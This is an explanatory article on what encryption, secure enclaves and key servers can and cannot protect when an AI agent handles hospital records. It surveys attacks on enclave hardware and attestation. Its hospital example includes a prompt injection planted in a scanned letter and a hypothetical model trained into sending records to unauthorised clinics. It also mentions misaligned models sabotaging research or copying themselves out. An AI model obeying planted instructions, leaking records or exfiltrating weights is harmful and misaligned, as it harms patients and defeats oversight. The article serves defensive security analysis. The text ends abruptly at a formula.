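# What encryption can and cannot protect when the threat is the AI model itself

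## Whom does encryption keep out, and where does the model stand?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Banks, hospitals and messaging services rely on it, and so do the companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies need to protect their models, which are expensive to build and in some cases dangerous in the wrong hands, and the questions, documents and records that customers send. The usual threat is a thief, a spy or a prying employee. But models now also read mail, run commands and make payments, so security engineers have to consider harm that comes from the model itself. Encryption does far less against that harm, because it only keeps out those who don't have the key.

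### Keys, hashes and signatures

Cryptographers call readable data *plaintext* and its encrypted form *ciphertext*. Converting between them requires an algorithm, which anyone may know, and a key, a string of bits that must stay secret. *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government* (Barker, 2020) defines the key as a value that lets only the entities that know it perform or reverse the operation. An entity may be a person, an organisation, a device or a process (a running program). The preferred cipher for new products, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Even the shortest has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for an attacker to try one by one.

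AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so both sides need a copy. If every pair among a thousand parties needs its own key, that makes 499,500 keys. Public-key cryptography eases this problem by giving each party two mathematically linked keys, one to publish and one to keep secret. It is slower than AES, so computers commonly use it only to agree on a fresh AES key, then encrypt the bulk of the data with AES.

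Data can be *at rest* on a disk, *in transit* across a network or *in use* in a computer's memory while a program works on it. Encryption is well established for the first two. Data in use is harder to encrypt because ordinary programs cannot compute on ciphertext. Confidential computing reduces the exposure by running the program in a secure enclave, an isolated area of hardware that can prove which code it is running, but the data is still plaintext inside the enclave.

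Encryption protects *confidentiality*, which means that nobody unauthorised learns the data. *Integrity* is a separate property, which means that nobody has altered or deleted the data without detection. A hash function helps protect integrity by turning data of any length into a short value of fixed length, with two inputs that share a value being infeasible to find. A hash alone detects little beyond accidental changes, since an adversary who changes the data can compute a new hash. A digital signature addresses this by combining the hash with the signer's private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check the result.

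A valid signature shows who signed the data and that it has not changed since, but not that it was right to begin with. Barker notes that message authentication codes, a similar check that uses a shared secret key, likewise do not detect errors that occur before someone generates the code.

Secrecy has a similar limit, because a cipher keeps out only those without a key and cannot protect the plaintext once a key holder has it. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes this limit in messaging services where only the users' own devices can decrypt messages. Such systems deliver a message securely, he writes, but "don't dictate what happens to it next". A recipient can take a screenshot or paste the message onto a public website even when the encryption has worked perfectly. Green was responding to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption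 and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether AI models are compatible with that kind of encryption. The answer depends largely on whether the model has access to the key or the plaintext.

### Why the model is on the holder's side

A trained model consists of *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and whoever copies them has the model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security firm and the AI company that makes the Claude models. *Inference* is running the trained model on an input to produce an output. The computer converts the text into numbers, multiplies them by weights, applies a simple function and passes the result to the next layer. In rough form one layer computes

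y = f(Wx),

where x is the input, W a table of weights and f the function. The multiplication needs the actual values. Encrypt x with AES and the result looks like random bits; multiply those by W and the output is noise.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that inference requires full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on ciphertext, would avoid this, but in 2025 they judged it too immature for inference at the necessary scale and speed. The access requirement applies to the computation as a whole. The text the model processes includes the user's data but not the weights, which are part of the machinery, so the model cannot necessarily recite them.

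They then say that a user of a confidential service should want something like an end-to-end encrypted channel to the model, in which "nobody except the data owner and the AI model itself" can read or manipulate the data. A messaging app has a person at each end, but here the model is one of the ends. The design succeeds when the model receives the plaintext and the host machine does not.

A chatbot that only answers questions can do damage with the plaintext mostly through its answers, but an *agent* can also take actions. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives it tools for taking actions. The tools usually need *credentials*, which are passwords, tokens or keys that prove to another system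 that the holder may act.

### One request at a hospital

Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that can summarise patient records and send email. A cardiologist asks it to summarise a patient's record and send the summary to the patient's family doctor. Suppose also that the AI company follows the design in Anthropic's research sketch *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which protects the data more strictly than an ordinary cloud service. The request is then handled as follows.

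1. The record sits on the hospital's disks. Ciphertext.
2. The record system checks the assistant's credential, decrypts the record and passes it to the assistant's software, which joins it to the cardiologist's request. Plaintext, in the memory of the hospital's computers.
3. The software sends the combined text, the *prompt*, to the AI company over an encrypted connection. Ciphertext.
4. The company's API server, which receives requests, decrypts the prompt, cuts it into the word fragments that models process and encrypts it again. Plaintext while it does so.
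5. The inference server takes in the encrypted prompt. A small trusted program, the loader, decrypts it and feeds it to the chips that run the model. Plaintext, with the weights in readable form beside it.
6. The output, a summary and a request to send an email, leaves the loader encrypted and travels back by way of the API server. Ciphertext between machines.
7. The hospital's software decrypts the output, finds the email request and carries it out, presenting its own credential to the mail server. Plaintext.
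8. The message arrives. Plaintext for the recipient, whoever that is.

Engineers can shorten this list or put more of the readable stages inside enclaves, but they cannot remove the fifth step, because the hospital bought the model to read the record.

The model can read encrypted data without holding a key, as long as the system delivers the plaintext to it. The loader decrypts the prompt and the hospital's software logs in to the mail server, so the model never sees the decryption key or the login credentials. The cardiologist likewise reads the chart on her screen without having memorised a 256-bit key. Many organisations already keep their keys in a key management service (KMS), a server that applies a policy on who may use them. With a KMS, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic put it, the condition for decrypting changes from "knowing the key" to having authorisation under the policy. The assistant's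 software has that authorisation and uses it on the model's behalf.

However, the model is on the holder's side only for data that reaches it. If the hospital's record system decrypts one patient's file for each request, the model can't read the other files, but if the assistant's credential opens the whole archive, the model can read all of them.

### Six adversaries

Security engineers begin with a *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what needs protecting. The table shows the hospital's threat model.

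| Adversary | What the adversary does | Does a key stand in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| Disk thief | Carries off a drive with patient records, or one with the model's weights | Yes, unless the key is on the drive too |
| Eavesdropper | Records traffic between the hospital and the AI company | Yes, for as long as the cipher holds |
| Cloud administrator | Controls the machine on which the model runs | For stored data, if someone else controls the key. For data in memory, only if the model runs in an enclave |
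| AI developer's employee | Logs in to servers, or changes the rules for releasing keys | Sometimes. It depends on who may edit the rules and who reviews the code |
| Stranger who plants instructions | Sends the hospital a letter containing text meant for the assistant | No. The hospital decrypts the letter and feeds it to the model |
| The model | Misuses a record it has received, or the email tool | No. It receives the plaintext in order to work |

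Encryption works best against a thief who steals the disk, and US health rules reflect this. The federal health department's *Guidance to Render Unsecured Protected Health Information Unusable, Unreadable, or Indecipherable* treats properly encrypted records as unreadable to unauthorised people, provided that nobody has breached the key.

The cases in the middle of the table depend on engineering. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a host administrator reading memory among the attacks that the company's confidential computing prevents. It also lists the risks that remain: flaws in the inference code, an application that logs the records it handles, a corrupt administrator of the key-release system, and physical attack. It is harder to say whether encryption keeps out an employee. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone allowed to edit the KMS policy can in effect decrypt the weights,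 however well the policy is written. To address this, Anthropic's own design accepts only signed programs that several engineers have reviewed.

Neither threat model lists the AI model as a party. NVIDIA names seven parties, from the model provider to the end user, and specifies what each is trusted for and what each must not get. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name three (the model's owner, the data's owner and the service provider) and assume that none trusts the others. Their attacker controls everything outside the enclave, while the model runs inside it. Omitting the model is a reasonable choice for documents about keeping people out, but a hospital would be wrong to read "confidential" in them as "safe from the AI".

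In security terms, the model is an *insider*, a person or program with legitimate access that it can misuse. Hospitals often deal with human insiders by taking away access they don't need. A developer can likewise take away an employee's right to decrypt prompts without affecting the service, but the service can't run unless the model has the plaintext.

If the hospital ran the model on its own computers, the outside cloud administrator and the eavesdropper on the line to the AI company would drop out of the table, but the last two rows would stay the same. Green argues similarly that once a phone has a capable general-purpose agent, it no longer matters whether the model runs locally or on trusted cloud hardware, only who gets to talk to it. He is concerned with governments asking a citizen's agent whether its owner cheats on taxes, not with models that have aims of their own, but the access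 at issue is the same.

### The same email, for three reasons

Now suppose that the summary goes to an address that has nothing to do with the patient.

Perhaps the model erred. Two family doctors share a surname, and it picked the wrong one.

Perhaps a stranger manipulated the model by adding a line in tiny print to a scanned letter in the record, instructing any software that summarised the file to send a copy to a certain address. This is called *prompt injection*, in which text planted in a model's input makes the model follow someone else's instructions. The stranger didn't have to break a cipher or steal a password, because the hospital's own systems delivered the letter to the model, encrypting it at every stage where they should have.

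The model may instead have pursued an aim that nobody authorised. For example, if its training rewarded quick confirmations from outside clinics, it might have learned to send full records to whichever office replies fastest, whether or not that office is entitled to them.

NIST draws nearly the same lines. It separates attacks through hostile data, such as prompt injection, and models with deliberately planted backdoors from uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality or integrity. Its examples of the last group are models that pursue misaligned objectives and "specification gaming", which is meeting a target in a way its setter did not want. An honest mistake would have to go in the same group, since nobody tampered with the model, but it is worth treating separately because the remedy may differ. A hospital might fix the mistake with a better address book, but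 that would not help against a hostile letter or a badly trained model.

Encryption cannot help the hospital find out which of these happened. A cipher computes

c = E(k, m),

where m is the message, k the key and c the ciphertext (in practice there is also a starting value). The reason why m came to be written is not among the inputs. In all three cases the hospital's software presents the same valid credential, the mail server accepts it, and the message travels over the same encrypted connection. If the hospital signs its outgoing mail, the signature verifies. The log has one line, and the line is identical each time.

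If the hospital required signatures on incoming documents, it could refuse letters from unknown senders, which would stop some attacks that manipulate the model. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among those who answered NIST that established security practice stays relevant to agents but needs adapting, and signatures are a fair example. A signature identifies the sender but does not show whether the text is safe. If a patient writes the hidden line on a form, and an honest clinic scans the form and signs the file, the hospital will find the signature valid and pass the line to the model.

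## How do secure enclaves and key servers protect a model while it runs?

At the fifth step of the hospital's request, the patient's record and the model's weights are readable on a machine that the hospital does not own and that the AI company may only rent. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read both, because its core, the *kernel*, has access to every program's memory. Cloud data centres also use a *hypervisor*, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and has access to all of them. Confidential computing uses hardware to block this access. A key server then releases the key to the weights only after the hardware has proved that the protection is in place.

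### Isolation in the processor

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate a single program. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, to create what engineers call a *confidential VM*. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that TDX hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold, and detects attempts to alter the memory or restore an old copy. The processor's cores still compute on plaintext, but an administrator who copies the memory from outside the virtual machine gets ciphertext.

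Engineers normally inspect a running program with breakpoints, traces and performance counters. An enclave disables these tools because any of them could expose the data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the chip has to enforce this isolation because if one kernel module enforced it, another could switch it off.

Isolating a whole virtual machine is convenient because ordinary software runs in it unchanged. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran language models under Intel's SGX and TDX and found TDX considerably easier to work with. With TDX, however, the owner must trust the virtual machine's entire operating system, whereas the paper's SGX set-up needed only a thin layer of supporting code.

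That extra trust can be misplaced even when the chip has no flaw. Many cloud services run on Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across many machines, and its administrators can open a command line inside a running workload. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that if the workload runs in a confidential VM, this gives the administrator root access inside the encrypted memory. Their system releases keys to one checked application instead of the whole virtual machine, and turns off memory dumps in the machine's kernel.

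### Measured boot and attestation

From a distance, a real enclave and a program imitating one look the same. *Measured boot* produces the evidence to tell them apart. As the machine starts, each stage hashes the next before handing over control, and a security chip folds each hash into a register:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ m),

where m is the hash of the stage about to run, ‖ joins two strings end to end and H is the hash function. Because nobody can feasibly run H backwards, malicious software that loads late cannot set the register to the value that a clean start would have produced. The hardware signs the final values, or *measurements*, with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The signed document is the attestation. In Anthropic's design it shows that the loader is the reviewed version and that debugging is off.

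On TDX, the confidential VM gets a report from Intel's module on the host and passes it to a separate Intel enclave on the same machine, which signs it. Intel calls the signed report a *quote*.

A measurement only helps if somebody has decided beforehand which values to accept. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the enclave's source code. Whoever compiles the code could still add a few lines that copy out the prompts. To guard against this, they prefer a reproducible build, in which the same source always compiles to exactly the same bits. The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, can then compile the code and compare the result with the published program. The enclave program is a generic loader that may serve many models and contains no secrets, so publishing it does the AI company little harm.

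### Extending the boundary to the GPU

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices with their own memory. Data travels between the CPU and the GPU over a connection called PCIe, where a malicious host could read it if it weren't encrypted. NVIDIA therefore has the confidential VM and the GPU agree on a key. One side encrypts the data with AES and puts the ciphertext in ordinary shared memory, and the other side reads and decrypts it.

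The GPU has to prove itself too. Schambach and colleagues set out the exchange for NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200:

1. The confidential VM sends the GPU a random number.
2. The GPU puts the number and its own measurements into a report and signs it with a key that it generated at start-up. A permanent identity key inside the chip vouches for the start-up key.
3. The verifier checks the chain of certificates and asks NVIDIA's servers whether the company has revoked any of them.
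4. It downloads the reference values for that version of the driver and firmware and compares them with the report.

Schambach and colleagues found that checking a TDX machine and an H200 together took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs. A live service would probably take a little longer, because they kept the verifier on the same machine to avoid network delay and skipped some checks because their Intel system was pre-production.

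When a model needs several GPUs, the data they exchange over their own fast links, called NVLink, also needs protection. Chrapek and colleagues report that the H100 encrypts neither these links nor the GPU's main memory, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Asad and Grunseid, who tested Blackwell chips, also describe the links as encrypted.

Some accelerators have no enclave features of their own. Engineers can then attach the device to the processor's enclave and rely on the hardware to keep other programs away from it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is not fully secure. In its own sketch, Anthropic considers the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator too immature, and for now relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building.

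### How the key reaches the enclave

The weights of a large model take up terabytes, far more than anyone would want to send through a key server. *Envelope encryption* avoids this with two keys. The model owner encrypts the weights W with a data key, then has the KMS encrypt the data key with a master key that stays in the KMS:

C = E(K_data, W)

w = E(K_master, K_data)

Engineers say the master key "wraps" the data key. The owner can leave both C and w in ordinary cloud storage, because neither is useful without the master key. The KMS handles only w, which is a few dozen bytes long.

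When an inference server starts, the enclave must obtain the data key. The sequence below follows the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic and adds a single-use challenge from *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article on a 2026 proposal for releasing weights.

1. Software on the host copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped key into the enclave.
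2. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the KMS, which sends a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys. It has the hardware sign a document containing the measurements, the random number and the temporary public key.
4. The enclave sends this document to the KMS together with the wrapped data key.
5. The KMS checks the signature, the certificates and the random number, and looks up the measurements in its policy. If anything fails to match, the enclave gets no key.
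6. The KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The enclave decrypts the data key with its temporary private key, then decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing old evidence. The public key has to be inside the signed document because otherwise someone who controls the host could forward a genuine enclave's attestation with their own public key and receive the data key.

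The hospital can protect its prompts in much the same way. Its software checks the enclave's attestation and encrypts the patient's record with the public key in it, so nothing outside the enclave can read the record in transit. In Anthropic's sketch, however, the API server also handles the prompt in plaintext. This makes the server a second place to attack, and Anthropic calls the server's security equally important.

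### Who runs the key server

The arrangement now depends on the KMS and on the people who can change its policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to put the KMS.

The easiest option is the cloud provider's own key service, in the model owner's account. Some of these services can already check attestations. But the provider has physical and network access to the service and could use it to decrypt the weights, which the enclave was supposed to prevent. An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account could do the same. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this attack on Amazon's cloud. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, finds the key that protects them, edits the key's policy to grant themselves decryption rights, and decrypts the weights. The intruder doesn't need an enclave, because attestation was only a condition in the policy they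 edited.

The model owner can instead run the KMS on its own machine, perhaps with a different cloud company. An intruder in the first cloud account then has no policy to edit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems too strong, because the owner's staff still administer the server, and an attacker can bribe or hack them. The owner also takes on the difficult work of building a secure key server, checking attestations correctly and protecting a connection that now crosses an outside network.

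In the remaining option, the KMS runs inside the enclave and generates the master key there, and the key never leaves. No cloud administrator can reach it, and the KMS needs no outside connection. But some enclaves have no permanent storage for secrets, so engineers may have to keep the key in the encrypted memory of an enclave that never shuts down. If that enclave loses power, the key is lost and that encrypted copy of the weights can no longer be decrypted.

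The KMS's policy needs upkeep wherever the KMS runs. Suppose version 4 of the loader has a bug that lets an outsider run code inside the enclave. The owner releases version 5 but forgets to remove version 4 from the list of accepted measurements. An attacker who controls the host starts version 4. The hardware correctly attests that version 4 is running, the KMS finds it on the list and sends the key, and the attacker uses the bug to copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The fix is to delete old entries, but a company with many versions running in many places can easily miss one.

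They also suggest logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they would keep the KMS disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights. An attacker with a forgotten old enclave would then have to wait until the KMS was connected.

### What RAND's security levels ask for

How strong the enclave needs to be depends on who might try to steal the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5. An SL1 system should stop amateurs, and an SL3 system should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. An SL4 system can probably withstand most standard operations by state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. An SL5 system could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states.

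Confidential computing enters at SL4, with the qualification "when available". Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise what RAND then requires of it:

- The enclave protects against physical attack.
- It generates and stores the key to the weights itself.
- It runs only code that the developer has specified in advance, had audited and signed. The audit must establish that the code does not leak the weights.

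The requirement about the key effectively means the KMS has to run inside the enclave, despite the storage problem. SL5 adds a policy that there should be no other way to recover a key.

RAND does not expect an enclave to be enough by itself. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security and for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines storing the weights. SL5 calls for eight layers and for storing weights on a completely isolated network unless they are in production use. Every inference should also take the same amount of time, so that an observer learns nothing from how long it takes.

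Much of this did not exist in mid-2024. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production and SL5 impossible to reach at the time. RAND suggested developing a machine-learning counterpart to the hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses keys on request without releasing them. The experts disagreed about much else at the upper security levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

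The main later development comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March, turns RAND's outline into requirements for buildings, staff and chips. Under the draft, data should arrive at the GPU still encrypted, and the GPU should block access by the host, whatever software the host runs. The GPU should also resist tampering wherever it holds plaintext, including in its computing cores.

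Current products fall short of this. Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code checking on Blackwell still depend on the processor's enclave. They also worry that an attacker could extract the weights by combining several operations that are each authorised. Checking signatures on the individual programs would not catch this.

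Their "Weight Enclaves" are bigger than the enclaves described so far. Each is an isolated network in a single building. It holds every system that needs direct access to the weights, and a physical cap limits how much data can leave.

RAND has not revised its security levels for model weights, but its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts them to research know-how, which a person can pass on in a short conversation. In an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with a few perhaps doing some of SL4.

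### What the protection costs in speed

Encryption takes time, and an operator is unlikely to adopt a safeguard that halves the output of its most expensive machines. The slowdown is usually measured by throughput, the number of tokens (word fragments) a system produces per second. Three studies compared protected and unprotected runs.

| Study | Model | Hardware | Throughput overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
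| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 | One Intel Xeon Gold 6530 processor, SGX | 5–6% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 | The same processor, TDX | 6–11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | One NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's cloud | 4–8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | One NVIDIA H200 with TDX | 35–63% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, standard software | One NVIDIA B200 with TDX | 34–39% |
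| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | Four B200s with TDX | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | Eight B200s with TDX | About 3% |

The single-digit overheads for processors hold only while the model fits on one processor. With two, TDX's overhead was 12 to 24%, and SGX's reached 230%, which made it unusable. Chrapek and colleagues attribute this mainly to the Intel drivers, which place data in the wrong processor's memory. Intel supplied hardware and other support for the study.

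Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, looked for the reason behind the wide spread on GPUs. They ran each test twice on the same host and disks, with the protection on and then off. The encryption itself turned out to be cheap. The expense lay in the processor's instructions to the GPU, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, a popular inference program sent around 185 instructions for each round of tokens, so that

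185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

of delay came on top of a round that otherwise lasted 4.5 milliseconds. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179.

Software can remove most of this loss by bundling the instructions into one and fetching the finished tokens in the background. With both changes, a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 showed no measurable loss in a test with short answers. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

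Bundling does not reduce the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs, which is greatest when answers are short. On eight GPUs, performance fell by about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. For training, which moves more data between GPUs, it fell by 10 to 13%.

The high H200 figures may have a similar cause. Schambach and colleagues used a small model with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens, and the loss shrank as the server handled more requests at once. They attribute the loss to extra copying between the processor and GPU. Neither team tried Asad and Grunseid's software changes on an H200, so it is unclear how much of the loss those changes would recover. If a vendor quotes a 3% loss, a hospital should ask which software the vendor tested and how long the answers were.

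### What vendors offer in 2026

In NVIDIA's reference architecture, a blueprint for other companies to build from, the AI company sends its model to the customer. A hospital, for example, could run a proprietary model in its own data centre. The weights would arrive encrypted, and a key-release service would unlock them after attestation. The AI company would not see the patients' records, and the hospital would not see the weights. NVIDIA says customers otherwise have to choose between handing their data to a cloud service and using a model whose weights anyone can download.

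Besides the risks described earlier, NVIDIA's list of exclusions includes *side channels*, which are clues, such as timing, that let an observer work out secrets. The operator can also still switch the machine off.

The most awkward exclusion for the hospital is a malicious guest image from the model provider, one of the parties it wanted protection from. The guest image is the software that runs inside the confidential VM and reads the records. NVIDIA expects the hospital and the provider to address this risk by agreeing on signed builds, permitted network connections and logging rules, with a source code review where the stakes justify it.

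Cohere, an AI company, offers a hosted service called Model Vault Encrypted. The customer's software encrypts each prompt with keys that the enclave generated, so Cohere's staff cannot read it. Cohere's *Security Model* lists what the customer still has to trust: the processor and GPU, Intel's attestation service, the process that builds the software, the software itself and the customer's own computer. Some of the firmware is closed source, so outsiders cannot inspect it, although attestation can show that it is genuine. Side channels and attacks with deep physical access remain possible, and an observer can still see when a customer sends requests, how large they are and which model they go to.

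The newest of the three, the Weight Custody Manifest, is a file format with a set of rules for releasing keys. The company OPAQUE published it as a developer preview in September 2026. The manifest accompanies the weights and names the software that may unlock them. Both the model's builder and the custodian who runs the key server sign it. The permission also expires, and a server that fails to renew it on time must stop answering requests and wipe its key, which limits how long a forgotten approval can do harm.

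OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an H100 and on Intel and AMD confidential servers. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration instead runs the key server and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the logic of the rules but skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. An Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the example the same way. The program released the placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, which shows that the policy check works but doesn't test the hardware. A valid signature also doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip, and researchers have carried out physical attacks on such chips.

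### The trusted workload

Siddique told Pogorelec that today's confidential AI "protects the customer from the model", whereas the new manifest protects the model from the customer. The claim about today's confidential AI is true only if "the model" means the company that supplies or hosts it. All three products are designed to protect the enclave from outside threats, on the assumption that the workload inside it can be trusted.

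In Cohere's design, the inference server is inside the protected boundary. The company lists trusted and untrusted components, from the processor to the load balancer, but neither list includes the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require the enclave program to use the weights and prompts only as needed for inference, but this is a rule for programmers and auditors, and the chip does not enforce it. The Agentic AI Foundation article says of software in general that "an attested application with an approved export function still has that function."

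Anthropic says it may one day have the loader refuse to run inference without a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests or answers. Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat". They expect many defences against hostile states to help against such models too, but their draft leaves measures specific to these models to later versions.

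## How have these protections been broken, and could AI break the encryption?

An enclave protects the hospital's records only if its memory encryption holds and nobody else can forge its attestations. In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated both protections, sometimes with home-made circuit boards and sometimes with software alone. They exploited the way chips use the AES cipher, mistakes in firmware and protocols, or information that encryption leaves visible, but none of them broke AES itself. In October 2026, AI disproved a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. This raised the more basic question of whether AI could break the cipher, because an attacker can write the search for its key as such a problem.

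### Circuit boards on the memory bus

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules. An *interposer* is a small board that someone plugs in between a module and its socket to record or interfere with the encrypted traffic. The table compares four attacks that use an interposer. DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer generations of server memory.

| Attack | Made public | Memory | Enclaves affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
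|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | A key for signing SGX and TDX attestations, and a program's signing key from an AMD confidential VM |
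| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | On TDX, another customer's plaintext and a false attestation |

WireTap and TEE.fail record traffic without changing it. They work because the memory encryption is *deterministic*. In simplified form the chip computes

c = E(k, a, m),

where a is the memory address and m the data. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer who can guess which values a program is likely to write can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values, without ever learning k. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used this to recover an Intel attestation key by watching the machine produce a single signature.

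Intel's earlier enclaves for desktop computers did not have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that it arrived when Intel moved enclaves to servers and raised the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Large AI models need the bigger enclaves, so they can't use the old design.

Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, as Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but confidential computing assumes a hostile kernel anyway. Schneier's post puts the time needed for TEE.fail at three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by a practitioner at the blockchain company Ritual, puts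 it at about 15 minutes, and at under 45 for WireTap.

Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with the traffic. The Battering RAM board behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place, says this leaves no trace. DDR5's different command format makes the redirection impractical, so De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built the DDRop board, which drops selected writes instead. The old contents stay in memory, and the processor later reads them as if they were new.

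Suppose a memory location holds "anyone may read this page", and trusted firmware overwrites it with "nobody may". If the second write is lost, the first instruction remains in memory and still decrypts correctly, because the chip encrypted it properly at the time. The missing guarantee, that a read returns the latest data written, is called *freshness*. Asad and Grunseid describe TDX as detecting attempts to restore an old copy of memory, but DDRop shows that this detection fails when someone tampers with the connection to the memory.

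On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used vanished writes to gain control of the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can access. They then switched a victim's machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory in plaintext. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the victim's machine kept running with its attestation unchanged.

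The $159 is the cost of parts per device when someone builds ten, excluding labour and research. A person has to visit the server once to install the board, and everything after that happens in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop runs at full speed.

### What a stolen attestation key undoes

A key server checks hardware only through a signed attestation. Anyone who holds a genuine attestation key can forge one on an ordinary computer by writing the approved measurements into a document and signing it. They can also include the server's random number and their own public key, which defeats the precautions against reused or forwarded attestations. The server then encrypts the key that decrypts the weights using the attacker's public key and sends it to them.

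The same forgery would work against the hospital. Its software would check the attestation, accept the program as approved, and encrypt the patient's record with a public key whose matching private key the attacker holds. According to The Hacker News (2025), the WireTap researchers said the key they stole allows "any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading the data.

Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. According to the forum post, they forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at the highest trust level. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them run a chat interface for a language model outside any enclave while the checks reported that NVIDIA's confidential computing was active. They did this without breaking into the GPU.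 Its attestation was genuine, but the forged Intel attestation removed the only assurance that the GPU belonged to the machine in question.

DDRop achieves something similar without stealing a key. The researchers launched a virtual machine containing their own software, overwrote the record of which software had started, and requested a report from Intel's module. The module signed the false measurement with its real key, so revoking stolen keys would not prevent this attack.

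The damage can also spread from one machine to a whole network. Secret, a blockchain system, shares one master key among all its validators, the computers that check transactions. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a single node's enclave, which was enough to obtain the master key. An AI company that encrypts every copy of its weights with the same data key has a similar problem. If each of N servers has a small, independent chance p of being compromised, the chance of losing the key is

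1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

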